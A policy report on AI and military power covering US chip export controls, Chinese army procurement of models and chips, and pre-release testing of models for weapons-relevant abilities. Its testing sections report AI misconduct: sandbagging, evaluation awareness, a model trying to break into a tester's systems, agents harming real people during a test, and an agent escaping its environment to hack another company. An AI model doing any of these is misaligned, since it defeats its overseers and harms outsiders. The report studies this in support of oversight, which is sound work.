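CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used benchmarks to compare publicly released models, so the figure doesn't account for unreleased models on either side. The CNAS report *Red Lines* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 12 months, according to a Chinese translation on the news site Huxiu. Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in late November.

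These figures are close to the formula's, but that is weak evidence that chip controls caused the lag. Eight months is shorter than any lag in the table. For compute alone to produce that lag at k = 7.2, effective compute would have to grow about 19-fold a year. More likely, Chinese developers make up some of the difference by distilling American models, renting chips abroad and designing models that need less compute. LongCat, for instance, uses only about 3 percent of its parameters (weights) for each word. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, credits Chinese laboratories' habit of publishing their models, which lets them build on one another's work.

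China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of only about 3 percent, the smallest on record. A gap that small can be consistent with a lag of eight months, because once most models get most questions on a benchmark right, months of progress may add only a few points. Hacking also matters more to an army than most of what benchmarks cover, and in July the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

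The frankest Chinese account of what limits progress is a leaked transcript of a meeting in May 2026 between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript (Feng 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an institution that had invested in the company vouched for it to the newspaper National Business Daily (李 and 温 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*). Liang also reportedly paused a funding round out of frustration that his remarks had become public (Stanciuc 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*), which suggests that they were real.

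Liang told the investors that DeepSeek wanted to train larger models and that only a shortage of compute stopped it. He said matching the largest foreign models would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei chips, not counting those needed for research. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, most of them only a month or two old. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations from the transcript, also quotes him as saying that China is almost level with the United States in talent and behind only in resources.

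His figures for the lag are less useful. In a single passage he put it at six to twelve months, at twelve to eighteen months and at two years, with a twentieth of America's compute. He was also asking for money to buy chips, so he had a reason to tell investors that his company was short of them. Still, he was describing a weakness in private and did not want it published, so his remarks are better evidence than most public statements by either side.

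### What China's army buys

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its unclassified tenders. Researchers at CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, have made the most use of them. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance, hacking and targeting in *China's Military AI Wish List*, and later extended the work to three years of requests. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists some of the tasks, including unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking and finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

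CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examines 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the same two years, with awards going to 1,560 organisations. State-owned companies and research institutes with old ties to the army were still the leading winners, though many private firms also won contracts.

A public tender shows that a military unit wanted to buy something and was willing to disclose it, but not that the goods arrived. The most secret programmes presumably don't publish tenders at all.

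The Chinese army's requests leave little doubt that it uses commercial models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes an August 2025 request for a system that would use a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. Other units wanted DeepSeek models for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". In March 2025, only about two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a unit in Anhui Province asked for a hacking practice range that could work with DeepSeek for "intelligent penetration". Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents requesting DeepSeek by name in six months of 2025. CNAS (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers whose models pose serious security problems for the United States,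 so the army also has other suppliers to choose from.

Some Chinese military units request export-controlled chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory studying how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors asked for sixteen H100s to run a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Alibaba model. The United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell H100s to China. Stored at eight bits per weight, the larger model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a single H100.

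The widest search for chips is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It covers more than 3,800 military and government purchasing records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a specific chip.

| Nvidia chip | Records that name it | Status for sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 177 | Restricted since October 2022 |
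| A800, a slower-linked version for China | 70 | Restricted since late 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | Restricted since it came to market |
| H800, a slower-linked version for China | 17 | Restricted since late 2023 |

These figures count documents, so they don't show how many chips the army has, and some of the A100 records may date from before the ban. The largest contract, from the National University of Defense Technology, was for a cluster of 474 machines at about $55 million, or roughly $116,000 a machine, which is too little for eight H100s in each. In January 2024 a unit of the army's Cyberspace Force wanted servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

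WireScreen also found failed tenders, supplier shortages and sellers that disguised their products. John Costello, who wrote its report, concluded that the controls "raised the cost of acquisition at every stage" but did not cut the army off. One workaround was to buy computing time from a commercial data centre inside China.

Nvidia says the quantities of chips the Chinese military has acquired are trivial. A spokesperson pointed out that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. That is a good reason to doubt that the army is training its own frontier models, but small quantities can still matter because sixteen chips are enough to adapt and run a model that a company has already trained.

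### Whether the delay reaches the army

McFaul and Bresnick argue that because the army relies on models from civilian companies, slowing those companies will also slow the army. The records support the claim that the army relies on these models, but slowing the companies will slow the army only where model quality is what limits it, and often something else may be. According to the Huxiu translation, CNAS judged Chinese models good enough for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but found that energy use and slow responses had kept the army from deploying them widely. In a September 2026 report for CSET, Andrew Lohn argues more generally that a lead in AI is worth little to an army without a plan for turning it into victories.

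An eight-month lag in a model's release makes little difference to a military unit that needs two years to connect the model to its sensors and train its officers. But once the unit has built those connections, it can switch to each new model within weeks, and from then on it will be as far behind as the companies that make the models.

The delay from chip controls probably matters most for hacking, because a better model can find software flaws that a weaker one misses. Searching another country's networks or reading everything spies intercept also takes a lot of chips, because many copies of a model have to run at once. Even for these uses, a shortage will affect the military last if the government gives it first claim on chips.

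### Drones and image recognition

Chip controls barely affect cheap drones, because the AI on them needs very little compute. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's forces use Nvidia Jetson Orin computers to run models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese-made set of labelled images for training a model to pick out the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Good pictures of destroyers are the scarce input for such a model, since a developer can train it on a few ordinary graphics cards.

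Russia is the clearest case. If it has a thousandth of America's AI compute, which is a guess, the formula would put it about three and a half years behind at a G of 7.1. Yet Russia used drones that apparently steered themselves to hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

Gupta and Reddie conclude that rules based on compute offer false reassurance, and want governments to test what a system can do to a target. They are right about targeting, but their argument is weaker for hacking, where the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models suggests that scale still matters.

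### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to make the chips it can no longer buy. There is good evidence that companies have changed course. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Nvidia could be shut out of the Chinese market even if Washington eased the controls, because customers and programmers would have settled on local products.

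Supporters reply that the investment was coming anyway. In 2017, five years before the chip controls, China adopted its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in 2020 the army made AI part of its modernisation goals, as Mishra and colleagues note. In 2025 Chinese regulators also banned purchases of two Nvidia chips that the US allowed, apparently to help domestic makers, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that favours the controls. But some of the money came after the controls. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race* describes a state venture fund of about $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing as recently launched.

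The reply is more convincing for the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese chips regardless, than for private companies. Liang said that he would buy as many chips as he could at a reasonable price, and that money was better spent on Nvidia's than left in the bank. Companies like his would have kept buying American chips if they could, and their orders and engineering time now help Huawei. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the memory maker CXMT. The agreement puts money into memory, where Huawei's shortage is worst.

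Money alone won't get Huawei past that shortage soon. IFP argues that Chinese firms can't meet even domestic demand, because American and allied controls keep the best chip-making machines out of China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, likewise expects Huawei to fall short of Nvidia. Switching to Huawei chips can also slow Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using them delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The critics are probably right that controls bring forward the day when China no longer needs American chips, but on Epoch AI's projections that day is after 2030, and until then the controls still slow Chinese developers.

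The claim that controls worsen the rivalry is harder to test, because the US and China were also fighting over tariffs. SemiAnalysis considers China's cut-off of rare earth minerals and magnets part of the backlash against the controls, and reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick described renewed Nvidia sales as a concession to get those shipments back. Missiles, aircraft and drones all use such magnets, so a policy meant to slow China's military can also threaten the US military's supplies.

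## How models are tested for weapons-relevant abilities

Pre-deployment tests measure a model's abilities directly, while chip controls use computing power as a rough stand-in for them. The most developed tests for military misuse cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and its testers worry that a militia could use it to black out a city. They start with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attackers are, what they have and what they want. The militia in this scenario has five competent programmers, $50,000 and six months, but nobody who has broken into an industrial network. A model that greatly improves this group's chances may be of little help to a large state's hackers, so a result for one kind of attacker doesn't carry over to another.

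The testers then ask experienced hackers where a group like this would get stuck. The programmers can probably trick an employee into giving up a password. They are less likely to know how to get from the office network to the computers that run the substations, or how to cause an outage that engineers can't reverse within minutes. The tasks should measure the model's ability to do these two things. The testers can't attack a real electricity company, so they build a copy of such a network on isolated computers and have the model attack it.

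A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers used it badly. Testers therefore try to draw out its full ability, a process called elicitation. They use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, give it hacking tools and plenty of time, and rewrite the instructions when it gets stuck.

Uplift is how much better people do with the model than without it, so testers need a comparison group. They recruit programmers with the militia's skills and randomly assign half to work with the model, while the rest use the internet and other tools anyone can already get. Measured uplift shrinks if those tools include free open-weight models. The smaller figure is the fairer measure of what this one release would change, but it can hide a trend, because no single release looks dangerous if every model adds a little to the one before.

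Testers set a threshold before they see any results, such as a doubling of the share of teams that cause a lasting blackout. Otherwise, a company with a launch date will be tempted to explain away a worrying result. The threshold should be somewhat below the level that would be dangerous, because tests can miss part of a model's ability and users find better ways to work with a model after its release.

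Finally, specialists try to make the version that customers will get help with the attack. They record how long this takes and whether they find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works for almost any forbidden request. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has studied more than 30 leading systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of skilled work may deter an impatient amateur, but an intelligence service can spend months on the task.

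This last stage matters much less for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer has to use the ability tests alone to decide whether to release it.

### Task sets, expert probing and trials

Few tests follow the whole sequence. Testers usually combine several methods that each cover part of it, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, the model it announced in April 2026.

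The cheapest method is an automated task set, a large collection of problems with known answers that a computer can score. Testers can run the same set on every new model and compare the results. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a set of virology problems, compared with an expert baseline of 0.221, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's tests). The score is less alarming than it sounds because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

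In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. They can find dangers that nobody thought to put in a task set. Their judgments are subjective, though, and a virologist who notices a model's mistake may forget that a less expert user would have followed it.

An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. In Anthropic's virology trial of Mythos Preview, participants who had the model wrote laboratory protocols with an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 in the comparison group. The model evidently helped, but one critical error is presumably enough to ruin the work, so a protocol with four is still some way from usable.

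Human uplift trials are expensive, and developers have tended to keep them small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave two groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. With groups that small, one unusually able participant can shift the average noticeably. Still, the institute listed no human uplift trials for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

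### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps people do laboratory work, rather than just write plans and protocols. The study ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

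The participants' tasks resembled the work of building a virus from its published genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do this. They got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory, an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and 39 sessions of four hours each. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

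| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who took part throughout | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 |

The main result was therefore null. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio in the first row runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. For growing cells, the difference just missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who stayed to the end (P = 0.025). The result for those who stayed is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may differ from those who dropped out.

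Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that AI increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, without noticeably increasing the number who finished.

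The chat records suggest some reasons. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices couldn't spot the errors. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching.

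This is the best experiment of its kind, and it is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn any student into a virologist. But it can't rule out danger from later models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about 64 percent of the time. The models are also more than a year old, and people have had more practice with AI since then. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back, and they warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

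Military misuse poses a further problem because armies don't have to rely on novices. A state weapons programme employs trained scientists who can spot a wrong reagent and ask better follow-up questions. However, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even a participant who completed everything would have been far from having a weapon.

### Biological and chemical findings on recent models

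Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines thresholds that reflect this difference between novices and experts. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

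Anthropic's recent models all fall between the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That description fits a government's weapons programme better than a terrorist cell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, also placed that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

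In November the company tested Mythos 5.2 with relevant experts on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements, presumably so they could use the relevant skills without designing a weapon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The participants had 16 hours, so if a working day is eight hours, the model saved them almost nine tenths of the time. In each scenario, 13 or 14 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in that time without it.

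Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and running computations, but it cited work that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. It might still be useful to a weapons programme with good scientists, who could discard the bad ideas and still save time. The time estimates also call for some caution, because they are graders' opinions about what would have happened without the model. The study could have measured this with a randomly chosen group that worked without it.

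Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have put it above. The complaint is fair, because the threshold is a description in words, and staff weigh many results against it after seeing them. Anthropic also updated the threshold for novel weapons in its August *Risk Report* (2026), the month before it published the Mythos 5.1 verdict. It may have had good reasons for the change, but this process is quite different from fixing a number in advance.

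*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, objects that the September verdict relied heavily on tests with human experts, possibly fewer than ten of them, and that no third party had checked the verdict. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between CB-1 and CB-2, each tied to a bottleneck that a model has eased. That seems sensible, because Anthropic already adds safeguards for models it places below the upper threshold, and stated levels would make its reasons clearer.

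The concern about trained users has a basis in practice. In September Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

### A government test of hacking

Hacking is easier to test realistically than biology because the work happens on computers. AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

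The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Long tasks like this also have an awkward mathematical property. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, the chance of completing the whole attack is:

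P = p^32

If the steps in an attack were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeds in 30 percent of attempts would complete each step about 96 percent of the time. At 93 percent per step, it would finish only one attempt in ten, and at 98 percent it would finish more than half. Real attacks don't meet these assumptions, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does. Testers who record only complete successes will get little warning of this change, so AISI has good reason to count steps as well.

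An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 83 percent of the time, provided that the failures didn't alert anyone. On a real network, failures might alert the company's staff, who would then start blocking the attacker's access. A simulated network without such staff is easier to attack.

Newer models have generally done better on Anthropic's own tests, which include finding flaws in open-source software and exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 scored modestly above Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1 equalled or beat Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. But armed forces and criminals do a great deal of damage with known methods, and a model that carries out those methods cheaply and around the clock would still speed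 them up.

### Why a score can mislead

The most common reason a test understates a model's ability is weak elicitation, which means the testers did not get the model to perform as well as it can. The teams that worked with Mythos 5.2 reported significant trouble with the product and its tools, which may have been unrelated to the model's ability. If so, a better-organised group could get more out of the model than Anthropic measured. Users can also work with a model for as long as they like and share what works, while testers typically have days or weeks.

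Fine-tuning can give a model abilities it lacked when it was tested. For example, an army could train an open-weight model further on its own documents. Testers can imitate this by training a copy on relevant material and running the tests again, but they don't have the army's data. The released model's test results are therefore only a lower limit on what a determined owner could get it to do. The developer of a closed model has some control over who may fine-tune it, unless someone steals the weights.

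Models may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which AISI calls evaluation awareness. This matters most for tests of what a model is inclined to do, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaves well only when it suspects one. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell such tests from real use.

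A related weakness of tests for dangerous abilities is that a model could deliberately do badly if it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic reported that its monitoring found no instances of this in Mythos 5.1, which is mildly reassuring, but the ways of checking may be getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One way of monitoring is to read the reasoning a model writes while it works, which helps only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI systems, argues that outside testers will need access to a model's internal workings, since the model may suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

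Scores can also be too high because models cheat, as AISI found on its hacking tests. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task unsolvable, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. It did no damage. A tester who looked only at final answers could mistake successful cheating for skill at the task, although an attempt to break into the testing systems also provides evidence about a model's hacking ability.

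Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took sustained action against real people outside the exercise. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest hacking tests in response, and that by 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits are clearly necessary, but a model with restricted internet access may do worse than the same model used by an attacker.

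### The missing tests for surveillance and targeting

Armies want models to translate intercepted messages, monitor satellite images, track ships and suggest targets, as the Chinese army's tenders show. Pre-deployment tests seldom measure how well models do these tasks, even though most military uses of AI are of this kind and don't involve biological weapons or attacks on power grids.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this is a serious omission. They write that biological and nuclear scenarios are largely hypothetical, while armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection, and civilians die when it goes wrong. Their main example is Israel's use in Gaza of Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which processed personal information to produce targets. They acknowledge that none of the three was a general-purpose model, but they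 expect such models to take over similar work because commercial laboratories are already adapting them with military data.

Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that an adversary could use a commercial model to help find and follow people. General-purpose models learn from enormous quantities of text and images that include personal information about civilians, and outsiders can extract some of it by questioning the model. Limits on computing power or on publishing model weights don't address this, so the researchers suggest removing personal data from training sets and keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

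The proposal to remove personal data from training would help with a model that has memorised somebody's address. It would do little to stop an army from using a model to search its own phone records and camera footage, because the model could still read a list of calls.

The main objection to testing for these uses before release is that the abilities are too ordinary. Newspapers, insurers and hospitals buy models to summarise documents, recognise vehicles and match names across databases. A threshold low enough to flag a model that helps an intelligence officer would flag every useful model. A higher one would miss the models that matter, since small, freely available models can already do much of the officer's work. Testers checking for help with biological weapons can look for rare expertise that few customers need, but there is no obvious equivalent for target selection.

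Developers run some tests in this area, but mostly to check whether the model refuses. For example, Opus 5.5 handled harmful requests less well than Opus 5 in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. Such results are useful for assessing a public chatbot, but of little use for predicting what happens when an army holds the weights or has a contract that permits the work.

Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from such tests. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the company considered the result inconclusive, because recent models do so well on the test that it no longer distinguishes between them, and because the targets were simulated people. A test of surveillance ability would probably have the same problems.

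The objection is convincing as a reason not to hold back a release because of such tests, but weaker as a reason not to measure anything. Some of the harm comes from scale and error, and testers could study both before any army fields a system. They could give intelligence analysts the phone and camera records of an invented city, let half the analysts use the model, and count how many people each analyst followed and how often they picked out the wrong person. An army could use the error rate when deciding whether to adopt the model, and a government could use the change in the number of people followed when deciding whether to grant an export licence. No one seems to have published a trial of this kind.

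## Who tests before release, and what a result can change

A worrying test result has no automatic consequence in the United States or Britain. Neither country requires developers to submit models for government testing, so the developer usually decides what to do about the result. The European Union has binding rules on testing, but they don't cover systems built only for armed forces.

### From result to consequence

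Suppose a developer learns that its new model doubles the share of amateur teams that can black out a simulated city. It could release the model anyway, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a similar one. It could postpone the release, which helps only if someone uses the time to improve the model's safeguards or repair the grid's software. It could add filters that catch requests for such help. It could offer the model only to selected users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it limited Mythos Preview to organisations that defend computer systems. Or it could withhold the model, although its own staff would probably keep using it and a spy could still steal the weights.

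A developer that runs a closed model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw the model after release, so a danger that the tests missed lasts only until the developer notices and acts.

The developer of an open-weight model has to finish testing and decide whether to release it before publishing the weights. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models for more safety tests. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, judged that it still fell below the company's danger threshold, and published the weights that August. If they had run the same experiment in September and got a worse result, they could have warned people but could not have recalled the weights.

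Developers can get some evidence from real use by offering a model over the internet first and publishing the weights some months later. Meanwhile, they see what people try to do with it. Armies that want their own copy have to wait, as do hospitals that want to keep their patients' data on their own computers.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump set up the current American scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The scheme's benchmark measures only one dangerous ability, hacking. Several departments had 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and choose a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model passes the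 threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

A developer may ask the government whether a model in development would be covered. If it would be, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners get access, which may be weeks before general release, although Breaking Defense (2026) described them as coming before publication. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials only a weekend would still comply.

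The order sets no penalty for a bad result. Officials may share their assessment with the developer, but one clause bars using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were also not blocking releases when the Commerce Department signed earlier testing agreements in May, though their reviews could affect how and when models came out. The government's main leverage is export law, which the Commerce Department used ten days after the order to take Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline.

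The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Thirty days is probably enough for automated hacking tests, but it is too short for human trials like the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices.

### The framework of August 2026

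A White House official announced on 3 August that the details of the tests were final but did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The next day, officials presented the framework to a small group of companies, which agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know the details.

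It is harder to tell which companies actually submit models. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that every major American laboratory took part in government reviews. Yet in June the White House was still urging Meta to sign up (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). In late August the NSA wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

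The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security, and that officials have not clearly defined the last two terms. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and they want versions that are nearly ready for launch. Results for such a version are more likely to hold for the released product, but the developer has little time left for substantial changes.

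During the review, the model is supposed to stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the company's employees may lose some of their access. These restrictions would be an improvement, since most earlier proposals ignored developers' own use of unreleased models. They were also timely, because OpenAI had just disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

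Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. This may suit an administration that wants to encourage American open models, but testing these models after release is too late. Even companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they could voluntarily submit a model.

The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Anthropic used to decide for itself who could use Mythos, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. By July both companies needed government approval for their lists, according to two people quoted by CNBC and cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House says participation is voluntary. The selection affects fairness, because a place on the list is valuable, and security, because access could leak from any partner.

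### The Commerce Department's testing centre

Before June 2026, the main government tester of American models was CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, which Carvao (2025) interpreted as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld.

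The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consultative role in setting up the scheme, but does not list the department among those the NSA director must consult before designating a model. About a week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models.

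The halt can't have been complete at first. NIST's page on the centre, titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. In July the centre and its British counterpart also assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. Perhaps the instruction applied only to American models.

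The centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head by November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered agencies in September to call AI "Super Intelligence".

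In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

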